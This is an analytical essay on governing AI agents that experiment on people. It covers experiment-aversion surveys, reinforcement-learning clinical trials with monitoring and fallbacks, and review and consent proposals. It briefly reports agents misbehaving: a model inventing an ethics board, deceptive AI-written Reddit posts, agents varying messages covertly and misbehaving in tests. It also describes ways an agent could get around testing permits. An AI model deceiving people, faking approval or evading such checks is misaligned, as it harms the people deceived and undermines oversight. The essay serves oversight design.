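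Even a precise figure would apply only to this challenge, where internet access was open, the filters were off and some prompts were faulty. An assistant that books restaurants, for example, works under very different conditions. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

Outside a laboratory, an incident becomes public only if somebody notices the behaviour, realises that an agent is responsible and reports it, so the known cases tend to be conspicuous. Shambaugh could hardly miss a published attack that named him, but the flour suppliers in the earlier example would have no reason to suspect that an agent was comparing their replies. Covert experiments by agents could therefore be much more common than reported. News coverage can also exaggerate the number of incidents. A count based on headlines would include the refund test, in which nobody outside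 the simulation received a message.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* assembles 84 potential cases from 11 jurisdictions in which AI may have caused a surge of requests to public bodies. It concludes that such surges are probably widespread, mostly because language models make text easy to produce. A pattern across 11 jurisdictions is stronger evidence than one story, but these are only potential cases, and there is no count of the agencies that had no surge. Surges can also happen without agents that decide for themselves whom to contact. Many of the requests may have come from people who asked a chatbot to write a letter and sent it themselves.

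A real estimate would require a random sample of agents' logs from ordinary use. Reviewers could count how many agents contacted outsiders, how many told them something false, and how many varied their messages and kept the version that worked best. AISI could count the 19 actions because it had a transcript of every run. For agents in ordinary use, the operators and the companies that supply the models hold most of these records.

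## What surveys show about how people judge experiments on themselves

Meyer's A/B illusion is the idea that people object to comparing two practices they would accept separately. She and other researchers have since tested this psychological claim in surveys, and another team disputes their conclusion. The dispute bears on covert testing because it concerns whether users who learn of a secret test are angry about the experiment itself or about what the company did to them in it.

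Most participants in these surveys judged an imaginary experiment on other people. Someone who learns that she was in a real one may react differently.

### A checklist on a badge or a poster

In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, asked people to rate decisions made by invented characters. In the opening study, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections from catheters and thinks that a checklist of safety precautions might help doctors. Each of the 413 participants read one of four endings, chosen at random:

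- All doctors who perform the procedure will have the checklist printed on the back of their ID badges.
- All rooms where the procedure takes place will have a poster of the checklist.
- The director will run an experiment, randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster.
- The director will run the same experiment and, after a year, treat all patients in whichever way had the highest survival rate.

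Participants rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster and 2.74 for the two versions of the experiment combined. The experiment scored 0.94 standard deviations below the badge and 1.32 below the poster, which are very large differences for a survey. Repeat studies found smaller but still clear gaps.

The effect was weaker outside the hospital. The gap averaged 0.44 standard deviations in six other domains, including retirement savings and the design of self-driving cars, and there was no clear gap in a seventh, basic income. Education and scientific literacy made almost no difference, and healthcare workers disliked the hospital experiment about as much as the public did. The promise to use the results didn't reduce objections, so a belief that the experiment was pointless apparently doesn't explain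 them.

In the four studies where the researchers classified participants' explanations of their ratings, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% made this complaint about a policy imposed on everyone. Meyer and colleagues consider this difference inconsistent, because none of the descriptions mentioned consent and people have no more choice when a policy is imposed on them than when they are randomly assigned to it.

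More charitably, participants may have seen the word "experiment" and applied the familiar rule that hospitals normally ask for consent to research but not to management decisions. People who rely on that rule are not obviously confused, even though it may fit this case badly, since hospitals often treat such projects as quality improvement, outside the research regulations.

The education company Pearson met similar criticism after it randomly gave schools different versions of its maths and computer science software, two with encouraging messages and one without. As Meyer and colleagues point out, nobody seems to have objected to the earlier software, which had no such messages, and students who saw no messages attempted more problems. *Terracotta*, a paper describing a tool for classroom experiments, explains such protests differently. It argues that people object to a technology enrolling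 its users unilaterally, rather than simply to research.

### Whether the worst treatment explains the objection

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition* (2019). In six studies, participants judged either changes to company policy or experiments that tested those changes. When people accepted all the policies in an experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they rejected one of the policies, they rejected the experiment too, but less strongly than the policy itself.

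In an interview for Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn gives the example of a company that wants its employees to go to the gym. People accept an experiment that pays some employees €5 a visit but reject one that fines some employees for staying away, because they dislike the fine.

The two teams made different comparisons. Meyer and colleagues compared the average rating of the experiment with the average rating of each policy, using separate groups of people. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, show how this can mislead. Suppose 30% of diners can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert would each be bad for 30% of diners, but 60% would have reason to object to an experiment that gave them one or the other at random, even if none of them disliked experiments.

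The published percentages do not rule out this explanation. In the table, the column "A or B, at most" adds the objections to policy A and the objections to policy B, as if no one objected to both.

| Scenario | Object to A | Object to B | A or B, at most | Object to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
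| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

Objections to the experiment don't clearly exceed the maximum in any scenario. Some people would object to both policies, which lowers the maximum, but researchers can't tell by how much when each participant saw only one option. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the overlap by asking 99 new people to rate both policies, then used that estimate to pair ratings from the original data. The lower-rated policy in each simulated pair averaged 3.44 and the experiment averaged 3.48, so the aversion to the experiment disappeared.

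They did not reanalyse the hospital scenario, but they think its design is flawed. In the ending where the director runs an experiment, he has both badges and posters available and withholds one from each patient for no stated reason, which could cost lives. People who read the other endings never learn that there was an alternative. Another scenario has a similar problem, because a doctor who randomly assigns two blood pressure drugs appears unsure how to treat his patients and may be running an illegal trial.

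Meyer and colleagues had partly anticipated the complaint about the drugs. In one version, patients at a walk-in clinic see whichever doctor is free, and each doctor always prescribes the same drug, so chance decides the treatment even without an experiment. The gap shrank by about 30% but remained substantial. When the researchers repeated this version with a different group, the gap fell to 0.15 standard deviations and narrowly missed statistical significance.

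### Asking the same people about every option

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) used five scenarios and had each of 1,955 participants rate both policies and the experiment comparing them. They also used their critics' test, which compares each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the policy they liked less.

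| Scenario | Average rating of less-liked policy | Average rating of experiment | Ranked experiment best | Ranked experiment worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

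Participants rated the experiment below the less-liked policy in every scenario except self-driving cars. This is better evidence than the simulated pairs, which had suggested no aversion to the experiment in the genetic testing or retirement plan scenarios. It also weakens the objection to the hospital scenario, because participants could now see that a director who put up posters everywhere was choosing not to use badges.

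But seeing the options side by side may change people's opinions. The genetic-testing experiment averaged 3.60 when participants saw it alone in the earlier research and 3.17 when they saw it beside the two policies. That drop is almost as large as the aversion the new study found. The retirement experiment scored about the same both ways, 3.27 alone and 3.36 beside the policies, so it is stronger evidence of aversion.

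Even there, a third of participants ranked the experiment best. Across all five scenarios, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy. Heck and colleagues tested that figure only against zero, so some of these answers may reflect carelessness, but a quarter is too many to dismiss.

Another team, Nina Mazar, Christian Elbaek and Panagiotis Mitkidis, concluded in 2023 that the aversion is neither robust nor general. Mitkidis's business school, Aarhus BSS, announced the work under the title *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, which overstates the result. The team did find the aversion when they repeated an original study exactly, and it failed to appear consistently only in six studies that changed the scenario. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that these studies changed too many things at once,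 such as the number of hospitals and the questions about them. Long descriptions might also have bored people into giving uninformative answers.

Most likely, some people dislike some experiments as such, and how strongly they dislike them depends on the subject and the wording. The studies in *Critical Condition* concerned companies, where less is at stake than in a hospital, and the questions were more casual. For one study, Mislavsky and colleagues (2018) registered a plan to ask participants, "Is it okay for Amazon to do this?" People may well hold a shop to a lower standard than a doctor when judging what is "okay". ODISSEI, a Dutch research organisation, adds that neither team's original work used a representative sample of the population.

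The company studies more closely resemble tests by online platforms. Simonsohn concludes from them that Facebook's mistake was to make people's feeds sadder, and that users would have objected even more if it had done so to everyone. He advises companies to avoid objectionable treatments and not to fear telling users about their tests. If he is right, fear of a public backlash is a poor excuse for secrecy. Companies have a stronger motive to hide harmless tests if Meyer and colleagues are right, but users have just as strong a claim to be told.

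### Disapproving of an experiment and choosing it anyway

People who call an experiment inappropriate may still want someone to run it. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied this with a German programme that helps poor households replace inefficient fridges. Officials could send every household a letter stressing what it would lose by not taking part, put a reminder inside every fridge, or randomly assign each household to one of the two.

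When the researchers asked which option was morally most appropriate, 39% of participants chose the experiment. When they asked another group what they would do if they were in charge, 61% chose it. The researchers then told 500 people that one of their votes, drawn at random, would decide what happened to 200 real households. Of these, 72% chose the experiment, even though they could also have left the programme unchanged. Among 75 policymakers and practitioners, 67% chose the experiment.

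The gap between 39% and 72% is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't mean that a third of people act against their principles, because a participant who considers the letter most appropriate may have no objection to the experiment. The rise from 61% to 72% was not statistically significant, so the change of question seems to have mattered more than the real consequences.

Participants in the real decision also stood to gain from an experiment, because it would give them better information if they were later invited to predict, with a payment for accuracy, how well the letter and the reminder worked. Raising the chance of an invitation from 10% to 90% made no significant difference to their choices, but no group had a zero chance. Participants were also deciding about other people's fridges. The study shows that people will accept an experiment on strangers to learn from it, as a company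 does when it tests its users, but not how many of the 200 households would have agreed.

### What users expect of research online

Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users, who had posted an average of about 2,000 tweets each, and found that 62% did not know researchers sometimes used their tweets, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2018). If the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, so most users would still have been unaware. This weighs against the argument, sometimes made by companies and researchers, that people who use a public platform know what to expect.

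These researchers only read what people had already posted. If most users didn't expect even that, it is hard to argue that staying on a platform means accepting experiments that change what they see. Fiesler and Proferes (2018), in *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*, also found that attitudes depended heavily on who does the research, how they conduct and publish it, and what it is about. We would therefore learn little by asking only whether people "mind research". Someone might welcome a university using her tweets to study flu symptoms but object to a company using the same tweets to study her moods.

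Survey participants have agreed to take part in a survey, so they may be more favourable to research than people who refuse. Comments on news stories include the views of some people who would never fill in a questionnaire. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, used such comments to study the reaction to Facebook's emotion experiment. The anger had surprised the people involved, and *Unexpected expectations* traces it to different ideas among academics, technologists and the public about what research on a platform is. However, comments are biased towards criticism, because angry people write more of them than indifferent people do. They are good evidence of what kinds of objection exist, but not of how common each one is.

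The essay *Untangling research and practice* argues that researchers discussing the Facebook case focused on review boards and consent and missed what had upset people. It attributes the anger to growing discomfort with "big data", both in Facebook's everyday practices and in the study. This is consistent with Simonsohn's view that the experiment was not the main problem, but it suggests that his remedy is too narrow. Users who distrust a company's power over what they see may not be reassured to hear that each version of the feed was acceptable by itself.

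### When an AI system is the experimenter

In the scenarios above, a doctor, a manager, an official or a company decides to run the experiment, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people would judge an AI system that invents treatments and tries them out. If people judge an experiment only by its worst treatment, it should not matter who chose that treatment. But some participants in the research by Meyer and colleagues believed that experts already know, or should know, what works, and used this belief to defend untested policies or to criticise experiments. A company that lets an agent discover what works openly admits that it doesn't know, so it might face this criticism more often.

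The anger about the Zurich experiment on Reddit does not settle the question, because users had several things to object to, including the lack of consent, the AI authorship, the invented personal histories and the profiling. A survey could separate these objections by describing the same forum experiment to different groups and changing one feature at a time. It would also need to vary whether a person had read each message before it was posted, because people who object to an AI experimenter may be objecting to the lack of supervision. With 500 people in each group, the survey could reliably detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, by the formula used earlier for the Facebook study.

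Simonsohn suggests that companies unsure of their intuition should survey users about the treatments before a test. This works for a €5 gym payment but would be much harder at YouTube, whose agents keep inventing new changes. YouTube could ask users about the agents' limits instead, but *Critical Condition* suggests that people judge an experiment by its least acceptable treatment, and nobody knows in advance what that will be.

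### Acceptance by most people and consent from each

A survey can show what users expect and which tests many of them would refuse. A review board could use such results to check a researcher's claim that nobody would mind. But suppose 80% of a platform's users say they would accept a certain test, and the company runs it on 10,000 users without asking. The experiment would then include about 2,000 people who would have refused. The survey can't identify them, so the company could have kept them out only by asking each person. Likewise, if 80% disapprove of a test, the others may still volunteer for it.

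Surveys could also show whether debriefing repairs trust, but researchers would have to measure trust before the experiment, after the disclosure and again some months later. Comparing debriefed users with users who were never told would mostly measure the shock of finding out, because people can't lose trust over a deception they don't know about. It would be more useful to compare kinds of debriefing, such as a bare notice and one that includes an apology and the option to delete one's data. Researchers would also need to survey people who closed their accounts after the disclosure, because surveying only those who stayed would make the debriefing seem to have restored more trust than it did.

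## Ways to apply ethics review and consent to autonomous agents

Review boards already approve trials in which software chooses each participant's treatment. The software uses reinforcement learning, which means it takes an action, gets a score for the result and gradually favours the actions that score well. A board can't know in advance who will get which treatment on a given day, so it approves the permitted actions and the procedure for choosing among them. A similar approach might work for AI agents that experiment on people. Other proposals would have companies review their agents' tests, have platforms check agents before they reach anyone, or build the rules into the models.

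### Trials in which an algorithm picks the treatment

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang et al., 2024) describes a trial of Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. The trial enrolled 79 dental patients in Los Angeles, each for 70 days, between September 2023 and July 2024. Twice a day, an hour before each person's usual brushing time, the app's algorithm chose whether to send a prompt to their phone. It made 79 × 140 = 11,060 choices, far too many for a review board to approve one by one.

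The review board at the University of California, Los Angeles approved the study protocol and the consent procedures. Several features of the design made the algorithm's freedom small enough to describe in a protocol:

- The algorithm could only send a prompt or not send one. Another program drew the text at random from a prepared collection.
- The chance of sending a prompt stayed within fixed limits, so the algorithm could never settle on always or never prompting someone.
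- The algorithm's score was based on how well the person brushed, minus a penalty for prompting someone who had recently received many prompts.
- The researchers registered the algorithm publicly before the trial and avoided changing it along the way.

The penalty in the Oralytics score is worth copying because it accounted for the burden on participants, while the guardrail metrics in Kuaishou's shopping system measured only the company's interests. The penalty was there partly for a practical reason, since people who tire of prompts stop responding to them.

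HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, gives its algorithm a similarly narrow choice. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a version for people with slightly raised blood pressure. The algorithm chooses five times a day whether to suggest some activity. It can't send a suggestion if sensors indicate that the person may be driving, however large the expected benefit.

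The algorithm also keeps a running "dosage" for each person. At every decision point, it multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last one. The weight of a single suggestion halves after about 13.5 decision points, or just under three days. A high dosage counts against sending another suggestion. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* says HeartSteps "cannot explore arbitrarily", because too many interruptions burden people and drive them away.

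The HeartSteps researchers gave the algorithm this freedom in stages. In their first study, the app sent suggestions to 37 healthy adults with a constant probability of 30%, and the researchers used the results to design the algorithm and test it in simulation. In the later trial, 91 people received suggestions with fixed probabilities for the first week, according to *Did we personalize* (2023). In *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025), Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues recommend simulation as a routine step. Before trying an algorithm on real people, researchers build artificial participants from earlier data, vary the assumptions about how they respond, and reject algorithms that do badly.

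The approach is spreading to patients with more serious conditions. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial that will follow 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients for about 36 weeks and let an algorithm personalise the treatment for roughly half of them.

### What the trials logged and what triggered a fallback

Approving a range is useful only if somebody finds out when the software leaves it. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for each decision, Oralytics saved the data the algorithm had about the person, the probability of a prompt, the choice made and the score. Oralytics also saved the versions of the code and the starting values for the random numbers. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a team can use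 such records to replay past decisions and confirm that the software gives the same answers.

The team also planned a response to each kind of fault. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) turns this experience into guidelines that sort faults into three levels of severity.

| Level | What the fault does | Example | Response |
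|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Spoils participants' experience or the scientific value of the data | One person gets an unreasonable number of prompts | Fix it urgently |
| Yellow | Stops the algorithm learning or choosing properly | The algorithm can't get current data about a person | Send an alert, use a fallback and fix the fault soon |
| Green | Could mislead later analysis | Nobody has documented a crash and its repair | Record the details |

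A fallback is a procedure, chosen in advance, that takes over when the algorithm fails. Every morning, Oralytics prepared a schedule of prompts for each participant's remaining days. If the app couldn't fetch a new schedule, it used the last one. If the algorithm couldn't produce a schedule, each prompt had a 50% chance of being sent. If incoming data were faulty, the system stored them but did not use them to update the algorithm. The algorithm's server went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and for two more in January 2024, affecting 24. During both outages, prompts continued to go out from the old schedules.

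Tossing a coin is a safe fallback in this trial only because both options were harmless. For the invented streaming company, the fallback should be the plain notice that access ends on 31 March.

The monitoring did not catch everything automatically. Early in the trial, staff looking at a dashboard noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. A program had stopped waiting too soon and sent some people a blank schedule. An engineering fault also made the data of seven participants unusable, so the study had to exclude them from its analysis after they had given it 70 days.

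A worse mix-up happened in MiWaves, a trial of an app meant to help 122 people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm did not receive the update, and one participant got the option intended for another. The developers fixed this within a day. Trella and colleagues class it as a yellow fault, although giving someone another person's treatment also seems to fit their description of a red one. The error mattered little here because the only options were a prompt or no prompt. A board that approves a range should also examine how the team plans to rank faults, since the ranking determines how quickly the team responds.

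Neither trial broke its limits on the number of prompts, which is encouraging, but a program can check such a limit by counting. The trials also don't show that monitoring can contain an agent that writes its own messages, because neither algorithm could have invented a third option. Trella and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 guidelines that large language models raise new monitoring problems.

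One solution is to limit the agent to a finite list of treatments. A language model could draft 50 messages, a person could reject the bad ones, and an algorithm could then test the rest. This loses some speed, but a person can still read every possible treatment beforehand, which is the main strength of the clinical trials.

The alternative is to define the range by rules, such as "no false statements" and "no appeals to guilt", and check each message against them. A second language model could check the messages first, but it may miss the same violations as the model that wrote them, so people would also need to read a sample. Suppose one message in 200 breaks a rule. Staff who read 100 messages chosen at random would have a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of seeing no violations. They would have to read about 600 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

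### Two proposals a day and a board that meets fortnightly

Suppose the streaming company's agent proposes two tests every working day, or 20 a fortnight, while an ethics board meets once a fortnight and can examine ten proposals each time. An industry representative interviewed for a study by Corneli said that approval from a central review board typically takes a couple of weeks, so this board is not unusually slow.

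If the board examines every proposal, the queue grows by ten at each meeting. After a year of 26 meetings, the board has examined 260 of the agent's 520 proposals. A new proposal would then wait another year, and the page it was meant to improve may no longer exist by then.

Under range approval, the board sets the limits at its first meeting. It allows messages about dates, prices and programmes, forbids false deadlines and any mention of family or health, and caps the number of messages per person. If 90% of the agent's proposals fall within the range, 468 tests a year can start immediately and 52 go to the board, an average of two per meeting. The board can use its other eight review slots to inspect some of the 18 tests that start without its review in an average fortnight.

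The system breaks down if too many proposals fall outside the range. The limit is the board's capacity divided by the number of proposals.

| Proposals per fortnight | Growth of the queue if the board examines each one | Largest share outside the range that the board can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 200 | 190 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 1,990 | 0.5% |

A company with a very productive agent will therefore want a very wide range, which protects people less. The board can resist by limiting the number of tests as well as their content, since a company doesn't have to run every test its agent can generate.

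Range approval also lets through harms that the board did not foresee. If one in 100 tests within the range is harmful, about five harmful tests would run each year, and with 10,000 users in each, they would affect roughly 47,000 people. The board could require every test to begin with 500 users and expand only after a check. If the check caught the harm each time, the harmful tests would affect about 2,300 people.

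Companies could share an ethics review board, as universities do. The University of Michigan's board reviewed the study behind *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) for its own university and ten others, while the remaining eight arranged separate reviews. The study had no federal funding, so nobody required the universities to cooperate. A vendor whose agents run tests for 300 firms could have one range of tests approved for all of them. This would save a great deal of work, but a mistake by the board would affect the customers of all 300 firms.

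### Review inside the company

An internal panel can work much faster than an outside board because its members can see the code and logs and get a test stopped within the hour. Facebook set one up after criticism of its emotion study. In October 2014, it announced that a panel of senior researchers and staff from its engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams would more closely review research on deeply personal matters, such as emotions. Two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, later described the process in a law journal.

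Other companies have similar bodies. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, lists Microsoft Research's Ethics Review Program, set up in 2013, and DeepMind's own Institutional Review Committee, set up in 2019. He presents them as a response to the complaint that American review boards have become too bureaucratic and focus more on procedure than on ethical questions.

McKee also argues that reviewers should not belong to the research team or benefit financially from the results. A panel of employees struggles to meet that standard. Its members may own shares in the company, their managers may want the test to go ahead, and the people in the test have no say in who reviews it. Even conscientious reviewers can be overruled, as OpenAI's testers were when they felt something was wrong with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

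Hiring an outside board reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it. In a trade publication article by Coons, Rosenfeld, a former head of a commercial review board, recalls that people doubted ethical review could be done for profit. Sponsors and scientists, not research participants, paid for the reviews. A board that rejects too many studies may lose its customers. The think tank IFP sees lack of choice as the bigger problem, because university boards without competition have little reason to improve. It wants to let federally funded researchers choose among accredited boards. Competition would probably make boards faster, but it could also reward the most lenient one. Companies could instead pay into a common fund and let a third party assign a board to each application.

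Internal review has another weakness when an agent runs the experiment. Under Facebook's 2014 policy, a project got closer review only if someone recognised that it concerned emotions. An agent told to reduce cancellations may write the message about family viewing without anyone labelling it emotional research. The company would have to make the wording trigger the review, for example by holding back any message that differs in kind from those the panel has already seen.

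### Checks at the points an agent must pass

An agent can't experiment on people without some way to reach them. Recruitment sites, messaging services and the systems that assign users to live tests could therefore require proof of ethics approval, whatever model the agent runs on.

A recruitment site could let agents prepare studies but require a verified person to publish them, as was done voluntarily in the Explore Science demonstration. The site could also ask for evidence of ethics review. The US regulator OHRP registers review boards, so a site can check whether a named board exists. That check would have exposed the board that GPT-5 invented in the AI Village. To catch a false claim of approval by a real board, the site would need confirmation from that board.

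Email and social media companies are better placed than recipients to detect these experiments, because they can see that an account sent 200 nearly identical emails with one claim changed, while each recipient sees only one. But a shop that tests two subject lines for its newsletter produces the same pattern, and many users would object to their provider analysing their emails so closely. A limit on how many strangers an agent's account may contact each day would be simpler and less intrusive.

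These checks also require someone who can be held responsible for the agent. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that the penalties that restrain people may not work on agents, because operators can copy them, replace them or run them under changing identities. He concludes that accountability must rest on identifiable people or organisations, supported by records of what each agent did and which model it used. An agent's account could show its operator's verified name, so that recipients would also know whom to contact.

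Existing defences, such as those that hampered the Zurich team and the AI Village, mostly try to keep all bots out. But a site that blocks every agent it recognises gives operators a reason to disguise them. Agents that identify themselves as bots need legitimate access, with tighter limits than people have.

The system that assigns users to live tests is the best place for a check, because the company controls it completely. It could block any test without a permit specifying the type of treatment, the maximum number of users and an end date. A separate program should enforce the permit, much as ordinary programs enforce NetEase's guardrails offline, and the agent should be unable to change it.

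An agent could still get around the permit by giving everyone the new message this week and comparing the results with last week's. A chatbot could vary its wording between conversations without using the testing system. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own mail server would bypass all of these checks. The checks would work better against careless operators of mainstream services than against people who intend to deceive.

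### Rules inside the model

AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), aims to prevent serious harm "to users or others", so it also covers people who merely receive an agent's messages. It settles conflicts through a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from different sources. A flour supplier who receives an agent's email gives it no instructions, so the ranking does little for him, and he depends on the rules about harm and honesty.

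The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a more specific rule from an earlier version of the spec, against facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views". On a natural reading, this would cover arguments tailored to a stranger's inferred politics, as in the Zurich experiment. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to deceive or manipulate anyone they interact with.

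The documents are good evidence of what developers want but weaker evidence of how their models behave. OpenAI admits that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Anthropic's models misbehaved in the AISI incident and the simulated refund test.

Better training could reduce such behaviour, but it would not solve the problem of consent. A model receives only text and tool results, so it still couldn't detect a false claim like the one in the Zurich team's prompt. A model that accepts every operator's claim to have consent is easy for dishonest operators to misuse, but one that rejects all such claims will refuse honest researchers, who may then turn to a less careful model.

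A model may be part of an experiment that it can't detect. If a company's program tells one copy of the model to mention children and another to mention prices, each copy holds an ordinary conversation, and the random assignment and comparison happen outside it. A rule against experimenting on people without consent can't work in that case, because neither copy has the information needed to apply it.

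An agent could ask each person directly for consent before the study begins, at least in studies that don't depend on surprise. Alternatively, a review board could issue a digitally signed approval that names the study, the permitted treatments and an expiry date. An ordinary program would verify the signature before giving the agent access to its email or other tools. The signature would prove that the board approved the study, but not that each recipient had agreed, so the program would also need a list of the people who had consented.

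### What people can agree to before the treatments exist

The streaming company can't describe messages that its agent hasn't written, but it can describe the limits. A notice to subscribers might read:

> For the next three months, software will vary the messages you see about your subscription and compare how people respond. It will show the more successful messages to more people. You will see at most two of these messages a week. None will contain false statements or mention your family, health or debts. You can opt out in your settings at any time without losing any features. In April we will show you every message you received and explain its purpose.

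A subscriber who reads this learns the worst that the rules allow, though not what she will see. *Critical Condition* suggests that people judge an experiment by its least acceptable treatment. If so, the worst case is probably what she most needs to know. The promise means little if the company can't enforce the limits, so this kind of consent depends on range approval and monitoring.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to tell participants that AI is involved, how their data will be processed and whether their interactions will be recorded. Participants should actively opt in, rather than consent by leaving a pre-ticked box unchanged, and should be able to accept some uses of their data and refuse others. Software makes such choices easier to respect than a paper form. An agent's permissions could differ for each person,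 so that one subscriber gets only messages about prices and another gets no messages.

**Broad consent** would let people agree once to many future tests, which suits an agent that invents tests daily. In the Common Rule, the term covers only the storage and later use of identifiable data and biological samples, so broad consent under that rule does not authorise doing new things to people. Someone who agreed to varied reminders in January may not expect personalised arguments in June, so consent should expire after a few months and whenever the operator widens the range of tests.

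**Agreement in advance to be deceived**, which a commenter suggested for the Reddit experiment, suits studies that would fail if participants knew everything. It respects their choice much more than secrecy does, although it may attract unusually trusting or adventurous volunteers. A human researcher's lies are normally written into the protocol, but an agent could make up new ones as the conversation develops, so participants should also know which subjects are off limits for deception. For example, someone might agree to a false story about the purpose of a quiz but not to one about their bank account.

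**Opt-out** includes everyone who doesn't refuse. Suppose a company notifies 10,000 users, 30% of them read the notice, and 10% of all users would object to the test. Of the 1,000 objectors, about 300 read the notice and leave, while 700 take part against their wishes. If the company instead includes only those who read the notice and agree, it gets 2,700 participants and no objectors. The standard error is then about 1.9 times as large as with the 9,700 participants under opt-out. A company with millions of users can easily tolerate that loss of precision, but a small charity may not be able to.

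Debriefing is the one element that automation could clearly improve. A system with complete logs could send each participant a list of what they saw, which parts were false and what the truth is, even if it had told everyone something different. The list should come directly from the logs, because a language model asked to summarise its own deception might introduce new errors. McKee wants researchers to debrief people as soon as data collection ends, but an agent may never stop testing, so a fixed interval would work better, like the 90 days in the DETOUR Act.

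Withdrawal is harder in an adaptive experiment. Oralytics pooled everyone's data in a single model and updated it each week, so one person's brushing affected the prompts that others received. If a participant later withdraws, researchers can delete her records and recalculate the model, but they can't take back the prompts that her data already influenced. McKee recommends that consent forms explain when it becomes too late to remove someone's data. The form for an adaptive experiment may have to explain that some effects of a participant's data can't be undone after the first week.

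### What recent guidance covers

OHRP's 2024 exploratory workshop, *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI*, had talks on how to define AI, how researchers use it in studies on people, and how to govern it from data to deployment. Speakers came from universities, a consultancy and Google DeepMind, among others. A workshop can educate review boards, but it creates no duties for them or for companies.

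The guidelines for randomised trials of AI are more practical. They require board approval and debriefing for any deception, and they recommend that researchers check whether changes to the AI system during the study affected the results. They cover trials in which people evaluate an AI system, so they apply more to AI as the treatment than to AI as the experimenter. The monitoring guidelines by Trella and colleagues come closer to covering AI as the experimenter, but only for algorithms with a short list of permitted actions.

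McKee adds that ethics committees may not know what the latest models can do, and suggests that researchers also seek comments from colleagues who do. Committees could also limit an agent's approval to a named version of a model. If approval had lapsed with each new model, AISI would have had to reconsider open internet access sooner.

### Whether review would stop useful tests or drive them into secrecy

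Review would slow some useful tests. If a company has to wait two weeks to try a clearer fraud warning, its customers may be left with the unclear one until then. Range approval removes most of this delay for routine tests.

One implication of Meyer's argument is that a company may stop comparing two messages if it needs approval to test them but can show either one to everybody without asking. Users would then get the same treatments, and nobody would measure the harm. Applying the range to launches as well as tests would avoid this. If the agent may not threaten to delete children's profiles in an experiment, it should not be free to do so on the finished page.

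Companies can hide experiments most easily when the duty to seek review depends on what the work is called. If only "research" needs review, a company will call its tests "optimisation". Experiments are harder to hide if the duty applies whenever software randomly assigns people to different treatments, because the software has to record the assignments for the test to work. Regulators or auditors could look for those records. A determined company could avoid randomising, but its results would be less reliable.

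Small operators are a harder case. A café owner with an ordering chatbot can't convene a review board, and it would be absurd to require one before she tests two ways to offer a pastry. The chatbot's vendor could get a range of experiments approved for all its customers and require special permission for anything outside that range.

### Who answers when the agent departs from its protocol

A review board can suspend a human researcher who ignores the protocol, but if it suspends an agent, the operator can start another. The operator should therefore sign the protocol and accept responsibility for any departures from it, including unintended ones. Otherwise a company could gain from an agent's misconduct and blame the software.

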